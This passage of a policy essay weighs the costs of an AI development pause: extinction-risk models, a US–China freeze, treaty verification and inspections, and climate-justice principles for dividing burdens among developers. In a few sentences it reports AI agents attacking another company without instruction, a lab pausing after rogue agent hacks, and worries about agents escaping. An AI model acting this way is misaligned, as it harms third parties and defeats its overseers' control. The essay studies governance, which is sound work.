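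In Jones's second model, society takes a single gamble on AI at the start, and AI may also lengthen lives. With $\gamma = 2$, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year justifies at most a 4.9% risk of extinction. Even infinite consumption would justify only a 7.1% risk, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10% growth rises to 29%. In this model, then, the public's main loss from a pause would be longer life, not faster growth.

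The model also suggests that rich and poor people would disagree about whether to use the AI. With $\gamma = 2$, the formula becomes $v(c) = 7c - 1$, where $c$ is consumption relative to the American average. Someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13. If the AI carries a yearly risk of 1%, people who consume half the average or the average would use it, but someone who consumes twice the average would not. At 2%, only the person who consumes half the average would use it.

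This holds only if growth reaches the poor. Jones assumes the same 10% growth for everyone, but a worker who loses her job to AI while its owners get the gains would become poorer, so she has no reason to accept the risk of extinction. The distribution of the gains could therefore matter more to her view of a pause than the average growth rate.

Jones also leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. In *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, Houlden extended the model to cover pauses, but he later found an error in his code. The corrected version favoured a pause in some cases where the original had not, so a technical detail can reverse such results. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models several ways an AI takeover could end in extinction. It supports Jones's cautious results unless extra consumption can raise wellbeing without limit, and it concludes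 that society invests far too little in AI safety.

### People who aren't in the calculation

Both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each individual faces the same risk. But by that reasoning, Bostrom's limit of 97% would also allow killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Extinction is arguably even worse, because the survivors of such a plan could have children. Jones notes that people who see a difference between the two risks might want a lower limit.

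Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised related objections in the comments. One wrote that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another said that people want things a count of healthy years leaves out, such as a world that continues after them. A third reader defended Bostrom, saying that most people do care mainly about the living, as falling birth rates suggest. Bostrom replied that he endorses the standpoint of existing people only as one part of a more complicated view.

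Future people can change the answer a great deal. If a one-year delay costs 62 million lives and extinction would cost 8.2 billion, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about 0.76 percentage points. Now add 100 billion people who would be born later if humanity survives, and give their lives the same weight. The threshold falls to

$$\frac{62 \text{ million}}{8.2 \text{ billion} + 100 \text{ billion}} \approx 0.06\%$$

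which is below what even the 30-year-old required. With a trillion future people, it is about 0.006%. The calculation assumes that a year's delay doesn't reduce the number of people who will ever live. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the step before that, the idea that threats to human existence carry an extraordinary moral weight that ordinary risks don't.

Giving weight to future generations doesn't always favour caution. When Jones gives them nearly full weight and assumes that AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk of extinction rises to about 91%, because those generations would live longer. But Jones compares using AI now with never using it. A society that waits ten years and then succeeds still gives almost all future people their longer lives, so this result is a poor argument against a temporary pause. It would count against a pause that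 became permanent, which Bostrom lists among the dangers of a moratorium.

### Who gets asked

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 20% or even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide for herself and still want someone to analyse the options. But a surgical patient risks only her own life, while an 80-year-old who chose an early launch would also be choosing it for his grandchildren.

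The people who make the decision may not be typical of the public. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that actors who value only their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. An old or ill person who controls a leading AI company would have a personal reason to hurry that most of the people exposed to the risk don't share.

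Polls suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress. Gallup found in spring 2025 that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this meant developing AI more slowly. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for this position, so its figure deserves some caution. Gallup has no such stake and found a larger majority for a milder policy.

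Agreeing to slower development in general is easier than agreeing to wait two more years for a particular drug. To find out whether people weigh the costs as Bostrom and Jones do, a pollster would have to name the likely benefits and risks and compare answers by age, health and income. Under their models, support for a pause should fall with age and rise with income, but it may not, because people care about their families. Bostrom points out that an old person might want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, and a young person might want an earlier one for a parent's. Häggström, who is 58 and has more to fear from waiting than a student does, finds the idea of rushing towards superintelligence abhorrent.

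## How would the burden fall between countries?

An 80-year-old in Ohio and an 80-year-old in Shanghai have much the same reasons to want superintelligence soon or to fear it. Their governments' interests differ more, because each also cares which country develops it first. How much a country would lose from a moratorium therefore depends heavily on which other countries also stop.

### Stopping alone and stopping together

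A country that halts development alone gives up its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China halted too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. If an American halt lasted three years and everyone outside it kept their previous pace, the United States would end up about two and a half years behind China. If China had also halted, the United States would instead be about a year behind whichever country had been third.

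A halt that covered every country would roughly freeze their current ranking in AI. Under the MIRI draft treaty, the United States would keep its better existing models, but new training runs would face the same low limit everywhere. Owning far more chips than anyone else would no longer help it train better models, so Scher and colleagues count the loss of the American lead among the costs of their plan. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Both concerns can be justified, because a halt would keep the United States from extending its lead and China from overtaking it.

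The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a discouraging precedent. Under it, Japan could keep three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain kept. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.

A simple example shows when a government would accept a freeze. Say that winning the race is worth 100 points and losing it nothing, and that each government thinks it has a 60% chance of winning. (They can't both be right, but rivals are often overconfident.) With probability $p$, the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. A safe freeze worth $F$ points is then better than racing if

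$$F > 60(1-p)$$

If the freeze is worth 50 points to each country, both would accept it if they thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 17%. But if it leaves the United States ahead, it may be worth 60 points to the United States and only 40 to China. The United States would then accept it at any risk above zero, and China only if it thought the risk was above 33%.

Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. If the threat lowered China's estimate of its chances from 60% to 45%, China would accept the worse freeze at a risk of about 11%. If the threat works, it does little economic damage. If it fails, Chinese developers lose supplies and their foreign suppliers lose customers, even though no one has paused AI development.

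### What the two sides said in 2026

Donald Trump objects that only China would gain. In a post quoted in TheWrap's *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*, he wrote that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that China was the only one happy about the opposition to AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that the United States would lose the race if Congress rushed to regulate AI.

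This is a serious objection to an American halt, given how small the lead is, but a much weaker one to a halt that China also observes. It also assumes that the winner could control what it had built. Susan Rice, who proposed the negotiated freeze with China, doubts this. Her two main fears, described in The Contrarian's *What Do Dictators and Rogue AI Have in Common?*, are that terrorists or hostile states will use AI to make weapons such as new pathogens, and that people will lose control of AI agents. Both dangers would also threaten the country that finished first. Rice still wants America to win, but only "provided that the race can be won safely", as WKAR quotes her.

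Dario Amodei would accept an agreement with China if it either had "ironclad verifiability" or was so limited that cheating would not threaten a country's military survival. An agreement to report dangerous incidents could be limited enough to need few inspectors, but it would hardly slow AI development. An agreement to stop training frontier models would need inspectors in data centres across both countries.

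China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the September calls for a slowdown. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" serve no one's interests. An irritated reply was predictable, since Amodei had just written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

But Beijing also worries about who writes the rules. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports that a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China's rise. The suspicion is understandable, since Washington has already used national security to justify export controls. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Amodei's plan leaves authoritarian states until last, so China would be joining an arrangement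 that others had designed.

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) write in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that the United States and China aren't ready to slow down AI development but still have plenty to discuss.

### What states would have to do

The MIRI draft, an example of a strictly verified halt, would give each government 120 days to find all clusters of chips above the draft's size limit, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. Governments would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. The United States has the most chips to count, but most of them are in large data centres and could stay there. A country with many small clusters would have to move more of its hardware. If it had no suitable facility, it would have to build one or keep its chips abroad.

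Inspectors would monitor the declared sites continuously. Keeping two inspectors on site day and night takes about ten employees, or $2 million a year if each costs $200,000. This expense would be negligible for a $38 billion data centre, but at a national computing centre with $5 million worth of chips, it would come to 40% of the value of the hardware every year. The coalition's regular budget would come from the members of its Executive Council, so the United States and China might pay the inspectors. The host country would still have to pay for its own enforcement agency and accept foreigners in places where it keeps commercial or military secrets, although the draft allows for less intrusive methods at sensitive sites.

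If someone suspected a secret project, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But every member of the Executive Council would have to approve such an inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. They would therefore be the only countries able to block inspections on their own territory. The two would also decide on amendments, and the Council could ignore any changes other governments recommended.

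Tracking new chips would mainly affect the few places that make chips or chipmaking equipment. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the memory that AI chips need. The Council could cap worldwide production of AI chips, in which case Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of the revenue without having a vote. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would accept inspections without formally joining, as it does for its nuclear facilities, but this would be especially awkward because the inspecting body would answer partly to Beijing.

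Governments would also have to forgo new large models of their own. They could still have a good model in their own language, because the draft allows enough further training of a large open-weight model to cover more text than most languages have online. But they would lose independence, since the underlying model would come from abroad, with whatever flaws and political leanings its makers had given it.

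To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and, before it left, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to non-members. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb the data centres of any country that was trying to build superintelligence, whether or not it had joined. This threat formally applies to every country, but smaller states would have much more reason to take it seriously, because bombing a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war.

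### Why the task grows

Verification gets harder as chips and knowledge spread. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that governments can probably still track new chips, but that chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers left no records. Most computing power is still in a few large data centres, many of them American, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly. Governments that expect a moratorium may hoard chips before it begins.

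Better training methods would force inspectors to look for smaller clusters. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years at the low end of that range, and less than one at the high end. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Methods for training one model across many small sites may also improve. Governments could then ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, which would extend surveillance to countries with no large data centres.

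The division of the burden would change most if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model before the halt. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it might take only a few. The weights of today's best open-weight models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Inspectors would have to check what people were running on small clusters all over the world. Countries that had never trained a frontier model would therefore bear a heavier burden under a late halt than under an early one.

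More countries would also have to agree. If each necessary country has an independent 80% chance of joining, the chance that all of them join is 64% with two countries and only 11% with ten. Barnett therefore thinks a deal would be easier while the United States and China dominate AI and can bring in their allies.

Barnett wants governments to preserve the option of a halt by limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips, since they could rent computing power instead, and by keeping chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection. He considers the present costs of these proposals relatively small. That may be true for the United States, which already has the data centres, but a country that wants its own would bear costs long before any moratorium.

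### The nuclear comparison

The usual model for an agreement of this kind is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has been in force since 1970 and now has 191 parties. It grandfathers the five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), allowing them to keep their weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any, and they admit inspectors. In return, the treaty provides for their access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five undertake to negotiate towards disarmament.

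The treaty seems to have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them within a decade or so, and today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left. Members also got much of the promised technology. About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer members use radiation in medicine and farming. But suppliers have restricted sensitive equipment, and in 2008 they exempted India from their trade rules, which let it obtain the technology without signing the treaty or giving up its weapons.

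The five have kept their promise least well. The number of warheads in the world has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to roughly 12,000, mainly through American and Russian reductions. But none of the five has disarmed, and the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. A government asked to give up frontier AI in exchange for a promise has good reason to want one it can enforce.

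The MIRI draft would be fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because it would forbid superintelligence to everyone, including the two countries that run the coalition. Those two countries' advantages would be their vetoes and their better existing models. The draft would also be less generous than the nuclear treaty, since no article obliges them to supply other countries with models or chips, though Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible incentive to join.

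Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run a nuclear power station without building a bomb, though it can misuse some of the technology. A general-purpose model that can find flaws in a hospital's software helps engineers repair them, but it also helps attackers exploit them. Giving up dangerous models therefore means giving up more of the useful ones.

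The treaties also differ in how much failure they could tolerate. The world has so far survived four nuclear powers outside the non-proliferation treaty, but if Scher and colleagues are right about superintelligence, a single violation of an AI treaty could kill everyone. They use this risk to justify much harsher terms, which a government that doubts the danger will see little reason to accept.

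### Countries that are trying to catch up

Several countries have spent heavily on AI without reaching the frontier. Canada committed C$2 billion to computing power in 2024. In 2025 France announced €109 billion in mostly private investment, and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Much of this hardware would remain useful in a halt, because people could still run existing models on it. But these countries would lose the chance to train a leading model, which was part of the reason for building the hardware.

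A freeze between only the United States and China, by contrast, would at first help countries with smaller AI industries, such as France and the United Arab Emirates. Their developers could keep training models and might attract researchers whose work in California had stopped. But this advantage would probably last only until one of these countries approached the frontier. The United States and China would then have strong reasons to make it stop, and the United States could do so by withholding chips. A country might therefore spend billions on catching up and have to stop just before it succeeded.

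Countries that give up on their own models need permission from other countries to use theirs. According to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026), American officials already use export controls to decide which models are available to the public and which are limited to approved users. China is moving towards similar control and wants its most capable models closed. This would affect even American firms, because Chinese open-weight models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A French or Canadian company that had built its products on foreign models could lose access to the next version, and its own government would have no say in the decision.

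A halt would prevent countries from developing alternatives to the foreign models they depend on, but it would also stop those models from pulling further ahead. Open-weight models that a country had already downloaded would stay competitive for longer, and no foreign official could switch them off.

### Poorer countries

Most lower-income countries have no prospect of training a frontier model, so a limit on large training runs wouldn't stop any of their own projects. Their governments mostly ask for access to AI. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, proposed by China and co-sponsored by more than 140 countries, that calls for helping developing countries build AI capacity. In April 2025 dozens of African governments backed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa. Neither text is about a moratorium, so they don't show whether these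 governments would support one.

For many people in poorer countries, a year without better models might matter less than a year without electricity or an internet connection. More than two billion people are still offline, and a clinic that has never used AI could benefit a great deal from a model released in 2025. The missing improvements would matter more over a longer halt, because a model that could reliably replace a specialist would be most valuable in places that have no specialists.

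A cap on chip production could hurt sooner. If it doubled chip prices, a health ministry with $1 million to spend could buy only half as many chips, while a large American company could outbid it for the rest. Renting computing power would also become more expensive. The ministry would be paying for a halt it had no vote on, although, like everyone else, it would benefit if the halt prevented a catastrophe.

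## Who ought to be restricted?

Most people would probably call it unfair for a poor country's health ministry to help pay for a cap on chips. Some might object that the ministry didn't cause the danger, others that it can barely afford the cost or that nobody consulted it. These objections rest on different principles, which would also justify restricting different developers. Philosophers and judges worked out the principles for other problems, such as climate change, so applying them to AI means arguing by analogy.

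Five imaginary developers show where the analogies lead:

- A frontier company plans the $670 million training run from the earlier example. Its chief executive has warned that people could lose control of such models.
- A start-up is six months behind. It has raised $1 billion and has never made a profit.
- A university group with four chips is looking for a cheaper way to train language models.
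- A hobbyist has downloaded an open-weight model and is spending $95 on training it to stop refusing requests.
- A state-backed laboratory in a middle-income country plans a $5 million run for a model in the national language. It hopes to reach the frontier one day.

### Who caused the risk, who gained and who can pay

Climate ethicists largely agree on three principles, according to *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action*. People should bear the burden in proportion to how much they contributed to the problem, how much they benefited, and how much wealth they have.

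Henry Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, bases the first principle on the rule parents everywhere teach their children, that they should clean up their own mess. Someone who leaves their mess for others to clean up has no reason to stop making it, and gains at their expense. Shue concludes that anyone who has imposed costs on others without their consent should later carry an extra burden at least as large as the unfair advantage they gained. This is stricter than the usual rule that polluters must pay for their pollution from now on, because it also covers past pollution.

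On this view, the frontier company should bear the largest burden. But every emission of carbon dioxide adds to global warming, while a training run that goes well may hurt nobody. The analogy works only if exposing people to a serious risk counts as harming them. That seems reasonable, since a driver who races past a school has wronged the children even if they all get home safely. The start-up should bear almost as much as the frontier company because it would create much the same risk six months later.

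Polluters often reply that they couldn't have known about the damage. Shue thinks this confuses punishment with responsibility. It's fair to expect factory owners to clean up harm they couldn't foresee, though it would be unfair to make them pay double for it. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, finds unlimited liability too harsh. If someone steps on a spot on the ground and unknowingly hurts a stranger on the other side of the globe, Caney would make that person pay only if they gained from the step, and only in proportion to the gain.

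The inventors of the transformer could use this defence for their 2017 paper, but the largest developers can hardly use it for their latest models, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement in May 2023 that AI posed a risk of extinction.

The second principle, that those who benefited should pay, also applies to people who took no risks themselves. An early investor in the frontier company may have become rich without training anything, and a shop that uses a chatbot benefits on a smaller scale by saving money. Shue answers a similar point about poor countries, which also gained from the industry of rich ones, by saying that they mostly paid for what they got. The shop has also paid for its subscription, but the investor's gain is what remains after everyone has paid. A levy on annual profits would miss much of this gain, because a company can lose money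 every year while its shares become more valuable.

Under the third principle, those with the most resources normally contribute the most, regardless of who caused the problem. Shue imagines three people with yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900 who each give up a third. The poorest is left with $600, less than the $750 he needs to survive where he lives, even though the split seems to favor him because the richest pays ten times as much.

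Caney argues that the rich should pay even if they aren't at fault, because somebody blameless will pay in any case. If the rich don't, either the poor or the victims will, and the rich can pay without giving up anything they reasonably need. Some object that people will work less if success means paying more. Shue answers that people need some incentive, but not an unlimited one. In a pause, a weaker incentive to build frontier models might even be welcome.

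Caney combines two of the principles. He argues that those who cause climate change should pay for it unless this would push them below a decent standard of living, and that the wealthy should cover the rest. Among the wealthy, he thinks those whose wealth came about unjustly should pay more. In AI, the costs left to the wealthy would include the dangers of open-weight models that nobody can recall.

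Ability to pay is a good guide to who should fund the inspectors, but not to whose training run should stop. A rich country can buy solar panels for a poor one, and emissions fall no matter who paid. A frontier company could similarly pay for a hobbyist's safety tests, but its decision not to train a model wouldn't stop the hobbyist from training his.

### Equal rules, mild rules, free inquiry and consent

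Supporters of the rule of law want the same rules for everyone. Friedrich Hayek, for example, argued that general rules protect freedom, since lawmakers who can't single anyone out have less chance to favour their friends. Equal rules also make sense from the victims' point of view, because an engineered virus does them the same harm whether a large company or a small one made the model that helped design it.

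Shue's three incomes show that an equal rate can be unfair, but a rate is only one way to treat developers equally. An equal ceiling burdens small developers much less than an equal percentage or equal paperwork. If everyone had to give up a third of their chips, a university group that needs three of its four chips to run a model couldn't continue. If everyone had to write the same 200-page report, the group would suffer most. But if nobody could train above $10^{24}$ FLOP, a frontier company would lose its main project and the group would lose nothing.

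Courts in Germany and many other countries also require restrictions to be proportionate. A restriction must serve a legitimate aim, there must be no milder measure that would work equally well, and the harm must not outweigh the benefit. If the frontier company could prevent its agents from escaping by isolating its computers, the government should demand that and let the training continue. *Stop the AI Pause*, by Orrell, Thierer and Meserole, similarly proposes managing the risks with existing legal and regulatory tools, and creating new ones where needed, instead of freezing AI.

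Mild measures could fail and leave no time for stronger ones. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* made this objection when Amodei still wanted transparency rules first and binding rules later. He expected powerful AI within one or two years, but California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a transparency law. A defender of mild measures could answer that the same law can include a halt that applies automatically if a model fails its tests. This works only if the tests can detect the danger.

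In *On Liberty* (1859), the classic defence of free inquiry, John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict people only to prevent harm to others. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would not let a speaker shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. A paper on cheaper training is more like the newspaper article, unless someone has the chips ready to build a dangerous model the next day. Inquiry is also how people find out whether AI is dangerous, so a government that banned inquiry would have to rely on what it knew on the day of the ban.

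Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to the 2023 open letter, applies this thinking to AI. It defends the right of companies and universities to decide how fast to work. It also says there is a good but untested argument that the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, gives developers a right to train large models on lawfully obtained data.

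A chemist's right to read about nerve gas doesn't include a right to make it, so a right to read data may not include a right to build a dangerous model from it. A developer could reply that weights are only numbers, so publishing them is more like printing a book than making gas. That reply is more convincing for weights stored on a disk than for an agent that can act on the internet.

Finally, people who could die as a result of a decision should have a say in it. Political philosophers call this the all-affected principle. Robert Goodin, one of its defenders, accepts that it would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Having a say doesn't have to mean having a veto, which would stop all AI training if eight billion people each had one. Governments can also represent their citizens. Häggström's demand for a solid majority before anyone builds superintelligence is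 an AI version of the principle. By the same reasoning, people who would lose treatments or jobs because of a moratorium should have a say in it.

Applied to the five developers, the principles give these results:

| Principle | Frontier company | Start-up | University group | Hobbyist | State laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who create the risk bear it | Bears most | Bears nearly as much | Bears little | Depends on the model | Bears little for now |
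| Those who gained pay | Pays most | Founders and investors pay some | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Pays little |
| Those most able pay | Pays most | Pays some | Pays nothing | Pays nothing | Its government pays some |
| One ceiling for all | Stops | Stops if the ceiling is below its runs | Continues | Continues | Stops only if the ceiling is low |
| Least restriction | Stops if safeguards fail | Same | Continues | May modify, perhaps not publish | Continues |
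| Free inquiry | May study a model, but not release a dangerous one | Same | Continues and publishes | Continues unless harm is likely | Continues |
| A say for those at risk | Needs public approval | Same | Needs none | Needs none if the model is harmless | Needs none yet |

The frontier company ranks first or ties for first in every row, and there is no good reason to stop the university group's ordinary experiments. But if the group found a method that cut training costs tenfold, the frontier run would cost $67 million, and many more developers could afford one. The group would then be among those who create risks, even though it has gained nothing and caused no harm by itself.

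Whether to restrict a hobbyist who modifies a downloaded model depends mostly on how capable the model is. A weak model that stops refusing requests is a nuisance, but someone might use a strong one to learn how to make a pathogen. A hobbyist modifying a strong model should stop, however little he spent. But the company that published the weights also created part of the risk, and it can afford to pay for the consequences.

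### Does a small developer deserve an exemption?

Small developers usually ask for exemptions because compliance would cost them a larger share of their budget and because strict rules could entrench the leaders. Some writers on AI support exemptions for another reason. According to Astral Codex Ten, Quintin Pope, a participant in the 2023 debate on pausing, fears the concentration of power more than any other danger from AI. He would support rules that help small laboratories catch up with big ones and oppose rules that leave AI to a few supposedly safer companies.

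The difficulty is that an equally dangerous system remains dangerous in a small office. Suppose one leader and 20 start-ups each run a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the total risk is

$$1 - 0.99^{21} \approx 19.0\%$$

Stopping only the leader would reduce the risk to 18.2%, while stopping only the start-ups would reduce it to 1%. Exempting the leader would therefore be less dangerous than exempting the start-ups, though hardly fairer.

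Pope could reply that the 1% leaves out what the surviving leader might do with its power. This is a serious objection to exempting the leader, but it isn't a reason to allow 20 more dangerous systems, particularly if the government could help small developers in other ways. A start-up may reasonably distrust a promise of later help in exchange for stopping now, but its model would be just as dangerous.

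Caney's exception for the poor doesn't help the start-up much either, because it is meant for people who would otherwise fall below a decent standard of living, not for companies. If the start-up goes bankrupt, its founders may lose their investment, but most could find other well-paid jobs.

The state laboratory has a better claim, because its country may need AI for things like health care. Knight objects in *Climate Change and the Duties of the Disadvantaged* that Caney doesn't distinguish hard-to-avoid emissions from easy-to-avoid ones, and that he asks too little of the poor even where they caused the costs. Caney does accept that poor people should develop cleanly if they can without great cost to themselves. Shue's essay in the Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) likewise rejects both the denial of historical responsibility and the idea that a country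 may develop however it pleases.

A laboratory would have a weak claim to build a dangerous model from scratch if it could meet its country's needs by training an existing open-weight model a little further. Its claim is stronger if the existing models don't work in the national language or if a foreign government could cut off access to them.

The reason for the restriction doesn't apply to a small developer whose system is much less dangerous, so a university group doesn't need a special exemption to continue its ordinary work. A small developer with an equally dangerous system should have to stop like everyone else, but it has a good case for having someone richer pay for the tests.

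### Must a company stop alone?

Rich countries have often wanted to delay cutting emissions until poor countries act too. *After You* (Shue 1994) argues that they are not entitled to wait. The atmosphere can absorb only a limited amount of greenhouse gas without warming, so what one country uses is unavailable to others. A country that takes far more than its share harms others, and people should stop harming others whether or not anyone else does. Countries would have more discretion over cutting emissions if doing so were only a way of helping.

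Shue also points out that some reductions pay for themselves, such as those from efficient light bulbs. Refusing to make them means letting others be harmed when preventing the harm would also benefit you. AI companies can take similar steps, such as fixing security flaws that could let a thief steal their model weights. They should do this without waiting for anyone else.

A country that emits a tonne less carbon lowers total emissions by a tonne, but a company that stops all frontier training may not prevent a model from being built, because a competitor may build it instead. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".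 Suppose the leader has a 2% chance of losing control of the first dangerous model and its less careful rival has a 5% chance. If the leader stops for good and the rival continues, the risk rises to 5%.

This argument is weak because every company can use it. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong, and all five continue. The argument also doesn't justify refusing to pause at all, because a leader that is six months ahead can stop for almost six months and still stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten calls a version of this a "surgical pause" and notes that a leading company could in theory carry it out alone. The company would have to know how large its lead is and when its models are about to become dangerous, but it may not know either.

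If one company stops, others may also follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading laboratory to disclose a temporary pause, after OpenAI. But Anthropic was responding to incidents with its own models, so this is weak evidence that one pause encouraged the other. *We're not ready* similarly argues, with very low confidence, that a national ban could help even without international enforcement, because it would signal to other countries how serious the threat is.

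The duty of fair play, which H. L. A. Hart described in 1955, requires people who benefit when others restrict their own freedom under common rules to accept the same restrictions. The duty arises only once such rules exist, so it can't require the frontier company to stop first. But if the other companies have stopped and the start-up keeps training, the start-up benefits from the safety their restraint provides while taking their customers.

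Robert Nozick objected that people can't create obligations for others just by giving them benefits. If your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over loudspeakers, you don't have to give up a day to do the same, even if you enjoyed listening. George Klosko replied that this is true of benefits people can easily do without, but not of those nearly everyone needs, such as national defence. Preventing human extinction surely belongs in the second group.

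These arguments come from political philosophy, not from the AI debate, and they apply less strongly to the state laboratory than to the start-up. John Rawls thought that the duty holds only if the scheme is just, and the laboratory's country may have had no part in writing it. Shue compares a poor country to a starving person whose neighbour asks them to repair a leaking roof but offers no food. A middle-income country isn't starving, but it could fairly ask for something in return.

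The frontier company's duties therefore depend on what it would be stopping. If it can't keep its agents from attacking other companies, it should stop running them, because it would be harming people itself. If its own work is reasonably safe and only the race is dangerous, it has a weaker duty to stop alone. It should still offer to stop if its rivals do, and let outsiders check that it keeps its promise.

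### May the leaders keep their lead?

A ceiling on new training that exempts existing models would let the frontier company keep a model trained with $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP but limit the state laboratory to $10^{24}$ FLOP, 300 times less. In *After You*, Shue notes that climate policy would similarly require poor countries to accept, at least for a while, a lower level of economic activity than other countries have already reached and than they could reach themselves. He calls this an unprecedented sacrifice.

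Many people suspect that leaders want a pause for this reason. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic reportedly filed to list its shares only days before a June report that the university reads as a call for laboratories to slow down or pause. The timing may be evidence of Anthropic's motives, but not of whether a pause would be fair.

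Leading developers can argue that they won their lead legally, by hiring good people and risking their own money. No law forbade them to race, so punishing them would be hard to justify. But under Shue's distinction, asking them to carry a larger burden from now on isn't a punishment. The reason to ask is that they imposed risks on people who never agreed to them, and their lead is part of what they gained by doing so.

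How a company won its lead also matters. Caney compares two equally rich people, one of whom got her wealth through excessive emissions. Both can object that a tax would restrict their freedom or discourage investment, but only the one who didn't emit excessively can say she acquired her wealth justly. Similarly, a company that tested its models carefully has a better claim to its lead than one that skipped the tests to release its model first. Outsiders may struggle to tell the two apart unless the companies kept honest records and let someone inspect them.

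The best argument for letting the leaders keep their models is practical. A government can take a dollar from one person and give it to another, but if it gave a dangerous model to five followers, there would be six dangerous models. Making the companies equal would also remove the lead that allows a careful company to pause without being overtaken. So fairness gives a stronger reason to take some of the profits from the lead than to hand over the models, if the government can find a practical way to do it.

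### Who has to prove what?

According to Astral Codex Ten, David Manheim concluded in the 2023 debate that most disagreements about a pause were about predictions, not values. When nobody can prove a prediction, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) places it on those who want a moratorium, because governments don't halt most new technologies. The 2023 open letter placed it on developers, saying they should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive".

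Belrose is right about most technologies, but most of them can't kill millions of people. Drug makers have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people want to change that. Her case also relied on evidence that later events have weakened. She found it hard to imagine GPT-4 being substantially better aligned than it was, but by 2026 OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being instructed to. The attack doesn't prove better models would cause a catastrophe, but it makes the danger less speculative than it was when she wrote.

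Environmental law offers another rule, the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict versions of the principle are useless, because precautions create risks too. Belrose thinks a realistic pause would create such risks by pushing the least cautious researchers to countries without a pause and leading to illegal laboratories in countries with one.

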